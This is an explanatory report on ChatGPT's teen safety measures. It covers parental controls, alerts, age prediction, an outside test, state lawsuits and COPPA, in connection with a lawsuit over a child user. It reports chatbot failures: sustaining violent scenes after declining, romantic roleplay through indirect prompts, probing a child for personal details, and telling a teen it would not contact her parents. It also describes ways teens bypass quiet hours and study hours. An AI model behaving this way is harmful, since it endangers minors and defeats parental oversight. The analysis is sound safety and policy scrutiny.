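A parent needs their own ChatGPT account to use the controls. On the web, the parent opens Settings, selects "Parental controls" and "Add family member", and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager then receives a text or email with a link. Nothing changes until the teenager accepts. The parent can then manage the settings.

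A teenager can also invite a parent, who must accept in the same way. One parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so separated parents have to decide which of them gets the controls.

Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* explains that the sender also selects "My child" or "My parent or guardian" to state the relationship. OpenAI's instructions don't describe any check of this choice, so a teenager could apparently link to an older friend and list the friend as a guardian.

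Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent can't prevent the teenager from unlinking, but OpenAI notifies the parent when it happens. The parent then loses control of the settings and stops receiving alerts, while the teenager keeps the account. OpenAI doesn't mention notifying the teenager when a parent unlinks.

The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older, and OpenAI notifies both the parent and the teenager. OpenAI's help pages suggest that a mistaken age prediction can trigger this, so the parent of a 16-year-old could lose the controls even if neither of them chose to end the link. The parent may be able to send a new invitation, but the teenager would have to accept it.

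### What a linked parent can set

The table lists the settings and their defaults in late November 2026. ChatGPT Work, which appears in two rows, can run code and visit websites for the user.

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Announced or listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra limits on graphic content, roleplay and similar material | On | September 2025 |
| Improve the model for everyone | Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | On | September 2025 |
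| Reference saved memories | Use of details from memory in later replies | On, except in some regions | September 2025 |
| Voice Mode | Spoken conversations | On | September 2025 |
| Image generation | Creating and editing images | On | September 2025 |
| Quiet hours | Times when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Off | September 2025 |
| Study mode | Starting new chats with guided learning | Off | July 2026 |
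| Study hours | Scheduled times for study mode | Off | August 2026 |
| Health | Connecting health data to ChatGPT | On where available | By October 2026 |
| Cloud browser | Visits to public websites by ChatGPT Work | On | By October 2026 |
| Codex network access | Internet connections by code that ChatGPT Work runs | On | By October 2026 |

With these defaults, linking alone changes fairly little. A parent who links the accounts without changing the settings gets the content safeguards and safety alerts. But OpenAI can still train on the teenager's chats, and the teenager can still use ChatGPT at any hour.

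While the accounts are linked, the teenager can't change the settings the parent manages. A parent may be able to turn off "Reduce sensitive content", but doing so removes only that safeguard and doesn't make the account an adult one.

According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible American teenagers can connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT. If a parent turns off the Health setting, OpenAI deletes the synced data. The teenager can still ask general health questions in an ordinary chat, which is how MC1 allegedly raised her worries about acne and weight.

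### What a parent can't see, and when OpenAI sends an alert

Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations or follow what they are doing, and OpenAI's support staff can't give them a transcript. eSafety's *ChatGPT*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, also says parents can't read their child's conversations. So even if the mother in *Doe* had linked her account to MC1's in February, the link would not have shown her the selfies.

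A reasonable argument for this restriction is that a 15-year-old may not ask about contraception or her father's drinking if her parents can read the chat.

Instead of access, OpenAI offers parents alerts about a few serious concerns. At launch, OpenAI said that if its software detected possible signs of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people would review the situation. If they found signs of acute distress, the company would contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent had opted out.

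Trained reviewers also assess possible disordered eating before OpenAI alerts a parent. These alerts cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI also notifies parents if it permanently closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence. By late November, it was gradually adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about harm to others. OpenAI says alerts about violence may go through a different review process.

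An alert may briefly describe the type of concern, any action OpenAI took on the account, and where to find support, but it never includes the conversation. The reviewers presumably need to read some of what the teenager wrote, so they may know more about it than the parent does.

OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. They can take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked, and they stop if either the parent or the teenager unlinks the accounts.

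### The teen version

OpenAI automatically applies ChatGPT for Teens to eligible free and paid personal accounts it classifies as belonging to a minor, so parents don't have to turn it on.

The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It also reduces content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming, the restriction closest to what MC1 allegedly asked about. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it would also narrow ChatGPT's answers to teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. It expected to start within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026).

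Other features are meant to influence how teenagers use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* lists reminders to take breaks, reminders that ChatGPT is an AI tool, and suggestions to use study mode for homework. In study mode, a student who asks for the answer to an algebra problem gets questions and hints to help her work it out.

OpenAI also shows no ads to teenagers on any plan, while adults on the Free and Go plans may see them. The company says ads are "not currently shown" to teens, so it has not promised that this will last.

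Teenagers may also see a reminder to check for sensitive information before they upload some images. OpenAI's example is a photo of handwritten maths notes, where a student might not notice a name or address in the corner. The reminder would probably be less useful to a girl who is worried about acne, because she wants ChatGPT to look at her face. OpenAI calls it a reminder and does not say that it blocks the upload.

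### The under-18 principles

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 December 2025, in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). They contain four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and help from trusted people.
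- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
- Set clear expectations.

When it announced the principles, OpenAI also described safeguards that require the model to take extra care with self-harm, eating disorders and body image, harmful substances and dangerous activities, and explicit content, including sexual or romantic roleplay. The same care applies when a teenager wants unsafe behaviour kept secret. If a teenager is in immediate danger, the model should urge them to contact emergency or crisis services.

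Under the August 2026 update, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as added clarity about "appropriate relational interactions for teens". OpenAI then reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values on 29 October, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

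The August rules address one allegation in the *Doe* complaint, that ChatGPT can come across as a friend. But OpenAI's summary of the rules includes no limits on memory or follow-up questions, which the plaintiffs say also draw out personal information. A chatbot could follow these rules and still ask a 14-year-old how things are going at home. The rules also describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the models may not always follow them.

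### What was in place when MC1 started

By February 2026, when MC1 allegedly began using ChatGPT, OpenAI had introduced the first parental controls, the self-harm alerts and the original under-18 principles. It also had break reminders for long sessions and applied content protections to users who said at sign-up that they were under 18. It was also rolling out age prediction, which it said in December 2025 was in the early stages of release.

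In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers, a study-mode setting for parents, and alerts about accounts closed over violence. The August launch added study hours, homework reminders, image-upload reminders, alerts about disordered eating, and the rules on romantic language and emotional dependence.

During the first six months of her alleged use, MC1 could have had the content protections if OpenAI had classed her as a minor, but she could not have received a reminder before uploading a selfie. Her mother could have turned off memory and model training if she had known about the account and MC1 had accepted an invitation to link their accounts.

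### Training on minors' chats

OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to improve its models by default. The setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on when a parent first links to a teenager's account, and OpenAI's description of the teen version includes no exemption from training for unlinked teenagers. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the same default in late October, two weeks after the mother sued, and still listed it in late November.

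A teenager can turn training off in their own settings unless their account is linked to a parent's, in which case only the parent can change the setting. On a literal reading, a 16-year-old whose mother leaves training on can't opt out unless he unlinks the accounts. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a teenager's earlier opt-out stays in effect after linking.

A parent's opt-out may also not cover the teenager's existing conversations. OpenAI says these may keep their previous settings, with changes applying only to new conversations.

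OpenAI already uses an account's age category to withhold advertising from every teenager it identifies, without waiting for a parent to ask. It could turn off training on their data by default in the same way. That would address much of the *Doe* plaintiffs' concern about future data, but it would not settle their claims about data the company already has, or help children whom OpenAI classes as adults.

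### Why a linked account isn't consent

OpenAI describes linking as optional, and said at launch that the settings were optional so that families could choose what worked for them. Compulsory linking would shut out teenagers whose parents are absent or never answer the invitation. Most teen protections depend on the account's age category, so they apply whether or not a parent is involved.

The *Doe* plaintiffs' complaint is about consent before a child uses ChatGPT, and linking usually happens too late to provide it. Linking connects two existing accounts, so a teenager may have been chatting for months before a parent sends an invitation. OpenAI's linking instructions include no step for the parent to approve what the teenager has already shared or to accept the terms of use on the teenager's behalf.

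The controls also give her no simple way to refuse permission. None of the listed settings closes her son's account. She can block ChatGPT for part of the day with quiet hours, but he can remove the block by unlinking the accounts. If she unlinks them because she objects to his using ChatGPT, he can keep using it with less supervision than before.

A link could still help OpenAI in individual cases. A mother who opened the controls, saw that training was on and left it on would have trouble arguing that she didn't know about the later use of her son's chats. But this would be evidence about one family from one date onward, and the proposed class also includes people who used ChatGPT before OpenAI had parental controls.

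### OpenAI's case for letting teenagers in

OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access to AI, with protections designed for their age. In its July statement, it compares keeping them away from AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet and search engines until 18. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week.

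That figure is less informative than it looks, because the categories include almost any factual question and a teenager who asks one can also confide in the chatbot that same week. Adam Raine and MC1 both allegedly used ChatGPT for homework before they discussed more personal matters with it.

The argument about learning is stronger when it is about particular students. In the August announcement, OpenAI quotes Racquel Gibson, a maths teacher in Miami, who points out that some students have nobody at home to help when they get stuck. A patient tutor available at nine in the evening could help them a lot.

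OpenAI also argues that teenagers could end up on services with weaker protections. This is plausible, since a 15-year-old turned away from ChatGPT can open another chatbot within minutes. But in its July and August statements, OpenAI did not estimate how many teenagers would switch or how much worse off they would be.

Both arguments support letting teenagers use ChatGPT, but neither is a reason for OpenAI not to ask their parents first. A student whose parents agreed would still get the tutor. But a strict permission step would also exclude students whose parents never reply, and some of them may be the ones with no help at home. OpenAI would have to weigh their exclusion against the advice of the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the under-18 principles. In a statement that OpenAI published with the principles, the association's chief executive, Arthur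 Evans, says young people's experiences with AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults".

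## What do outside tests and the states' lawsuits say about these measures?

The most detailed outside test of ChatGPT for Teens came out on 7 October 2026, six days before the mother filed *Doe*. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran the test through its Youth AI Safety Institute. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer them something safer.

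Some of the institute's money comes from companies whose products it evaluates. Nair reports that one funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the first defendant named in *Doe*. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI's money would be a reason to go easy on the company, and the institute clearly didn't, but ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that other technology companies also fund Common Sense Media.

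### How the testers set up their accounts

Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched (13 July to 17 August) and half after (25 August to 28 September). The stated age was between 13 and 17 on most accounts and 19 on several. Some of the teen accounts were linked to a parent's account.

The testers typed in all these ages themselves, and ChatGPT never asked them to prove an age with a document or an outside check. The institute also reports that sign-up does not verify a parent's permission. Its testers opened new teen accounts after the August launch, so its report is first-hand evidence that the launch did not add a consent check.

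All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice mode or image generation. Because the second round came weeks after the first, a change in the results could be due to a new model rather than the teen version.

### A 13-year-old on an adult's account

To test age prediction, testers used the accounts with a stated age of 19 but wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about locker combinations, middle-school homework and summer camps, mentioned needing their parents to drive them places, and said outright that they were 13.

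ChatGPT's replies described the user as a minor and gave the correct age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The institute saw no extra safeguards, feature limits or requests to verify age.

OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals rather than just accepting the age a user states, and that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*, Axios). In the meantime, it gives users added content protections, though these are weaker than in ChatGPT for Teens.

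The test lasted seven days, half as long as OpenAI says it may need, so it can't show that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version for good. It was also too short to support the institute's warning that teenagers who register as adults "may never get" the teen version.

But OpenAI also concedes in its reply that a child can say she is 13 and still spend two weeks without the full teen protections. The testers didn't notice the weaker protections, although occasional, slightly more cautious answers would be easy to miss. MC1 had allegedly been using ChatGPT for about eight months when her mother sued, so if the system still classed her as an adult then, the two-week delay can't explain why.

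Within the teen version, a user's exact age seems to matter very little. The testers compared accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics.

### Alerts to linked parents

The institute's most widely reported finding was that no parent account received an alert when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, each in a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges.

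Alerts did arrive during the much longer tests of ChatGPT's answers. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, testers used another linked account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource. The parent account again received two alerts, but each came within an hour of testing on its topic.

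*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a figure that shouldn't be read as a success rate, since a parent who got 251 messages about one child would soon stop reading them. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more serious, because a single alert would have been enough in those cases.

OpenAI told the institute, which had shared a draft for factual review, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. According to Nair, the company also said that a technical issue may have delayed the alerts. ABC News quotes OpenAI as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

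The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it doesn't say how many were in each group. The linking delay therefore explains some of the missing alerts but not all of them. A technical fault could explain the rest, but the alerts would still have failed, for a reason parents could not have seen. Neither explanation applies to the accounts with a stated age of 19 or to the quality of ChatGPT's answers in a crisis.

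The institute's own theory is that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. Its evidence is thin, because an account with a long history has usually also been linked for a long time, and the test can't easily separate the two. The dates don't fit the theory very well either. The suicide alert from the second round came on 28 August, three days after that round began. The eating-disorder alert came on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched on that type of alert. A better test would be to link a new account, wait a week, and then hold one explicit conversation.

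OpenAI's defence of the delay is also relevant to consent. A company representative told Tech Times UK that linking takes time because OpenAI performs "several checks to confirm their identity", and warned of the danger of linking a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI did not say what the checks are. Testers were still able to link accounts for fictional teenagers to accounts for their supposed parents, so a completed link is weak proof that the adult is the child's parent.

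Even when parents receive an alert, they may find it hard to act on. Neither alert in the second round gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the testers continued discussing the same subjects. On one linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents.

### Referrals to help in a crisis

The institute tested ChatGPT with 390 mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from linked accounts with a stated age of 13, before and after the launch, and recorded what each answer included.

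| Share of the 201 answers that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

As the institute stresses, the teen version missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, but ChatGPT was already missing 23% before the launch. The difference is about six answers out of 201, and the institute did not measure how consistently its testers scored the answers.

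The drop in answers that include a hotline number is larger and more worrying. The share fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them in the psychiatrists' view.

OpenAI told Fried that, according to its own larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 over the same period. Both results could be right. The institute chose its prompts to cover many conditions, while teenagers may ask about drugs far more often than about mania. OpenAI's total could also have risen because more teenagers used ChatGPT or because the system identified more of them. Without the underlying numbers, OpenAI's reply doesn't refute the test.

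One allegation in *Doe* is that follow-up questions draw personal information out of children. Nearly every answer to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. The institute counts this as a loss because many of the questions were safety checks like those a doctor would make, such as asking whether the teenager felt faint. A chatbot that asks a child for less information may also be worse at recognising an emergency.

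ChatGPT still asked some personal questions. When a supposed 13-year-old asked about puberty, it suggested seeing a paediatrician and then asked how old she had been when her periods started.

### Protections that held, and some that didn't

ChatGPT refused all the institute's requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally did not explain how to self-harm, provide plans for extreme dieting, or help teenagers hide a problem from their parents. The expert reviewers considered much of its mental-health advice sound. Testers saw no advertisements on free accounts with a stated age of 13.

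ChatGPT refused less reliably when a request was indirect. It turned down a tester who wanted to kiss it, but played the role of a partner when asked whether it was cheating. It also continued some violent scenes immediately after saying it wouldn't.

Teenagers could get around two of the controls that parents set. Quiet hours shut the app, but a teenager could reopen it by changing the device's time zone. During study hours, deleting the "@study" prefix from a message returned the teenager to ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that the second workaround was intentional, because it had designed study hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is a reasonable design choice, but a parent who schedules study hours might expect them to be harder to leave.

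The testers also typed personal and sensitive information into teen accounts to see whether ChatGPT would warn them before they shared it, and it never did. OpenAI's help pages describe a reminder before some image uploads, but this test used typed text, so it doesn't show whether a girl uploading a selfie today would see that reminder.

### OpenAI's own under-18 evaluations

OpenAI has committed to including under-18 evaluations in its system cards, where it reports how new models performed in safety tests. The institute credits the company for this but says OpenAI has published no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims about the launch.

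Under-18 evaluations can measure how a model answers once it has been told that the user is a teenager, such as whether it refuses a romantic roleplay or recommends a doctor. They don't test any of the steps before the model is told. A model could get a perfect score and still give adult answers to a 14-year-old whose account says she is 30, if the separate age-prediction system fails to identify her as a minor. The scores also wouldn't show whether an alert reached a parent or whether a parent had agreed to anything.

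The useful figures for the questions in *Doe* would be what share of the minors who gave false birth dates OpenAI finds, how long it takes to find them, and how many of those it finds are under 13.

### Earlier tests

In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI replied that conversations can start out harmless and become sensitive, and that its work was ongoing, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The institute's testers got far fewer such answers a year later, which suggests progress, although the two groups used different prompts.

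Common Sense Media had already rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall on 23 October 2025, a few weeks after the parental controls launched, while acknowledging that its safeguards had improved (Common Sense Media, 2025). The following month the group tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and concluded that none of them was safe for teenagers seeking mental-health support (Common Sense Media, 2025). The chatbots often did well in brief exchanges, but their safeguards weakened as conversations went on, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025).

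The group also tested the parental alerts that November. It told Engadget, for the article *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that the alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive and sometimes never came. By September 2026, the alerts that did arrive came within an hour. OpenAI appears to have made them much faster, but their reliability is still in doubt. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one organisation, so another group should repeat the tests on new accounts.

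### What the states allege

At least ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026 over its safety claims, including those about children. Their complaints overlap with *Doe* on age checks, consent and parental oversight, but they rely mainly on consumer-protection law and don't depend on whether a child's contract is valid.

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT collects minors' data "with no parental oversight" and that tens of thousands of its users in Florida are under 13. It gives no source for that number where it makes the claim. The state makes its allegations, except those about OpenAI's public statements, "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but doesn't know them first-hand.

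The claim about parental oversight is too broad as worded. OpenAI had offered parental controls for eight months by then, and Florida cites the company's page about them in its first footnote. The state would have a stronger claim if it said that oversight is optional. The figure for children under 13 could prove very important, but so far it is only an allegation.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states' main charge concerns OpenAI's safety claims, but the states also allege that the company collected and used children's data without proper consent or appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, and Montana brings a claim under its privacy law.

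The states coordinated these eight suits, hired the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the suits should not count as eight separate investigations. Part of their evidence comes from whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions. This could be strong evidence of what the company knew, but it doesn't measure how often the age checks fail.

Oregon sued on 17 November and could draw on the institute's report. According to Nair, who read the 56-page complaint, that report is the state's main evidence on how the teen version performs. The findings about missing alerts, missed referrals and accounts that never switched all come from the report, so they have the same weaknesses in the complaint. In particular, the state will have to deal with the linking delay and OpenAI's two-week period for predicting an age.

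Rayfield, the state's attorney general, also went beyond that evidence in a press release stating that OpenAI's "age verification system frequently fails". The institute tested age prediction, and its testers never reached Persona's verification step, so their results don't show how often that step fails.

Oregon bases other parts of its case on OpenAI's own policies and help pages. The state quotes the company's statement that parents can "optionally link accounts" and argues that the alerts may therefore never reach anyone. It also claims that consent at sign-up is unverified. These points are easier to prove than the performance claims, because OpenAI wrote the documents and the institute's testers saw that a teenager can start without a parent.

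The system depends on parents to turn it on, so the number of families who link their accounts is crucial. Before testing the teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. The institute based that warning on experience with social media. OpenAI could show whether the same is true of ChatGPT by publishing the share of teen accounts that have a linked parent.

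OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to Oregon that the company's protections for different ages are industry-leading and that many AI products have none. He has a fair point about other products, but whether OpenAI leads the industry is open to question, at least for alerts. The institute found that some AI mental-health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, though these are specialised services with far fewer users, and phone calls would be harder to provide at ChatGPT's size.

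No court had ruled on Oregon's allegations when Nair wrote about them on 6 December 2026. The state is seeking at least $2.035 billion, civil penalties, and an order requiring OpenAI to use effective age assurance and make its parental controls and alerts work as advertised. An order in those terms would require OpenAI to get better at identifying teenagers and warning parents who had linked their accounts, but OpenAI could still let a 16-year-old sign up without asking a parent.

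## What happens when a child tells ChatGPT she is 12?

When a child tells ChatGPT her age, that could affect its reply, the age category on her account, and OpenAI's legal duty to stop collecting her data or delete what it has. The published allegations about MC1 describe only the effect on the reply, which took her age into account.

### How the reply can change when the account doesn't

ChatGPT writes each reply from the text it receives, which includes OpenAI's instructions, the conversation so far and any saved memories. If that text contains "I'm 12", the age influences the answer, much as "I'm vegetarian" would influence a recipe. This happens even if OpenAI has not written a rule about 12-year-olds.

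The account's age category is a separate record, which OpenAI sets from the stated age, its age-prediction model or a Persona check. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features", not a separate model. OpenAI's software switches these on based on the account's category. A reply that mentions the user's age doesn't change the category.

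OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each message a level of authority and ranks OpenAI's own messages above the user's. OpenAI can use its messages to vary the rules by "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this October 2025 version with the October 2026 revision and found the hierarchy essentially the same. A child's remark about her age is a user message, so the model can take it into account, but the remark doesn't itself add OpenAI's instructions for teens.

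To do anything outside the conversation, the model has to call a tool, which is a program that OpenAI or a developer has given it access to, such as a web browser. OpenAI could provide a tool for reporting that a user seems to be under 13, but its help page on age prediction doesn't mention one.

A stated age might still reach the age-prediction model, because OpenAI says the model's signals include the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "I'm 12" counts as a topic, or whether the system looks for stated ages. In the institute's seven-day test, telling ChatGPT "I'm 13" did not move any account to the teen version.

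The age can also drop out of the conversation when a chat becomes too long for the model to process, because OpenAI then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The memory feature may or may not save the age and bring it into later chats. ChatGPT could therefore answer a girl as a 12-year-old at one time and as an adult later, even though her account hasn't changed.

### What OpenAI says should happen

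OpenAI's under-18 principles are the closest thing to a rule about how ChatGPT should reply. In a statement for Safer Internet Day, OpenAI said they describe how its models should behave "when we identify that a user is under 18". It did not say whether a remark in a chat is enough to identify a user as under 18. The principles are for teenagers aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI offered nothing separate for younger children when it announced them.

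The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a subsection, "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting answers to the user's history without overgeneralising from it. On that reading, ChatGPT was right to take MC1's age into account. But advice about understanding a user's preferences doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do when the user is too young to be using it.

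In the August launch announcement, OpenAI said it automatically places people in the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they "state their age is between 13 and 17". A girl who says she is 12 is outside that range, but the estimate could still place her in the teen version.

On its help page about age prediction, OpenAI doesn't mention closing the accounts of children under 13. It tells users classified as minors that their account "stays active". OpenAI says only that it may keep or restore the teen protections if a Persona check shows that a user belongs in the teen version. On another help page, OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is not meant for children under 13", but doesn't explain how it removes them.

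ConductAtlas' *Children and Minor User Requirements* reproduces the privacy policy's clause on children's data as it stood in July 2026, before OpenAI updated the policy on 10 September. In the clause, OpenAI says that its services "are not directed to, or intended for, children under 13" and that it does not knowingly collect their data. The clause mentions investigating only in response to an emailed report, so it doesn't explain what happens when a child gives her own age in a chat.

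OpenAI is more specific about what other companies must do. Its *Under 18 API Guidance* requires developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products to comply with COPPA. It also bars them from using OpenAI's services to process the personal data of children under 13 without zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store the data it processes. One reason for the difference is that a company making a reading app for nine-year-olds knows its users are children. But the guidance shows that OpenAI regards storing young children's data as a serious matter and has a technical way to avoid it.

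### COPPA's two routes

The two halves of the privacy policy's clause match the two ways COPPA can apply to an online service. The law applies if the service is directed to children under 13, or if its operator has *actual knowledge* that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

Whether a service is directed to children depends on what it offers and whom it attracts, as well as what the company intended. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, looks at subject matter, visual style, animated characters, child-oriented activities, music, advertising and evidence about the audience. A colouring app with a cartoon bear would probably count as directed to children even if its terms said "adults only".

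ChatGPT would be hard to fit under this route because most of its features, such as writing code, contracts and recipes, appeal to adults. Many children still use it. In a 2026 survey cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT when asked about chatbots. But that age range includes teenagers, whom COPPA doesn't cover, and a service with more than a billion weekly users will have many children on it without being aimed at them. ChatGPT for Teens makes the question a little closer, because quizzes and homework help attract 12-year-olds as well as 13-year-olds.

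If OpenAI has actual knowledge that a particular user is a child, COPPA requires the company to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting more of the child's personal information. The parent can also review the data, have it deleted and refuse further collection. Personal information includes a photo of the child's face, so a selfie sent to ask about acne would count even if the child never gave her name.

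COPPA also bars companies from keeping a child's data indefinitely, under rule changes that most had to follow by 22 April 2026. OpenAI's promise to delete reported data "if appropriate" is looser, although the company may have chosen those words to cover mistaken reports.

### Does OpenAI know what a child types?

COPPA does not define actual knowledge. When the FTC issued the original rule in 1999, it gave the examples of a company learning a child's age from a registration form or hearing from a concerned parent. It also said that general-audience services had no duty to investigate their visitors' ages. A service that asks for an age in a neutral way can rely on the answer, even if a child lies. If the service later determines that the user is under 13, its duties begin at that point.

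The FTC's published answers to common questions cover a situation similar to MC1's. If a child reveals her age in a chat or comment and nobody in the organisation is aware of it, the FTC says the operator may not have actual knowledge. But the operator may have that knowledge if it monitors users' posts, if a responsible employee sees the message, or if someone reports it.

This guidance is for services where people write to each other on a site the company runs. On ChatGPT, the child writes to the company's own product, which processes and answers every message. The guidance doesn't specify whether software that reads a message to answer it is monitoring it, or whether "nobody in the organisation" means no human.

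OpenAI has a good argument that it lacks actual knowledge in these cases. Congress set a demanding standard by requiring actual knowledge, rather than making companies liable for whatever they should have known. It is hard to say that a company actually knows what a message says if no employee has read it. ChatGPT's reply is also weak evidence of knowledge, because ChatGPT can respond to a statement without anyone having checked whether it is true. It would respond in much the same way to a novelist writing in a 12-year-old's voice.

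The opposing argument is that companies often know things only through their computers. A bank knows a customer's balance even if no employee has looked at it. If knowledge required a human reader, a company could avoid COPPA by replacing its moderators with software, and the most automated services would have the fewest duties to children. OpenAI also does more than store the message. In MC1's case, ChatGPT allegedly acknowledged her age and used it to shape advice about her feelings.

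OpenAI probably has the better argument if the child mentioned her age once in passing and nothing outside the chat recorded it. Its position would be much weaker if the memory feature had saved "user is 12", because its systems would then store the age as a fact about that user and keep applying it. An internal label marking the account as a child's would weaken its position in the same way. If one of the trained reviewers who assess possible self-harm had read a chat in which a girl gave her age as 12, the FTC's guidance would point fairly clearly to actual knowledge. The reported allegations don't establish whether any of this happened to MC1.

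### What the enforcement cases suggest

In past cases, the FTC has alleged that general-audience services knew users were children even if no employee had read their ages. Yelp, the review site, paid $450,000 in 2014 after the FTC alleged that its app had accepted registrations from several thousand people whose birth dates showed that they were between 9 and 13. The FTC's theory was that Yelp knew their ages because it had asked for the dates and stored them.

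The comparison with Yelp only partly supports the argument against OpenAI. Yelp had a date-of-birth field and could have rejected anyone under 13 with a single line of code. Finding an age in ordinary conversation requires interpreting language, and the interpretation can be wrong.

The 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over its children's weight-loss app Kurbo is closer in one respect. The government alleged that hundreds of users had signed up as over 13, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access. They had in effect told the company that the age they gave at sign-up was false, as MC1 must have done if she signed up as at least 13. The settlement required the company to delete the data it had collected illegally and destroy any algorithms derived from it. But Kurbo was aimed at children as young as eight, so the government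 could show that COPPA applied more easily than it could with ChatGPT.

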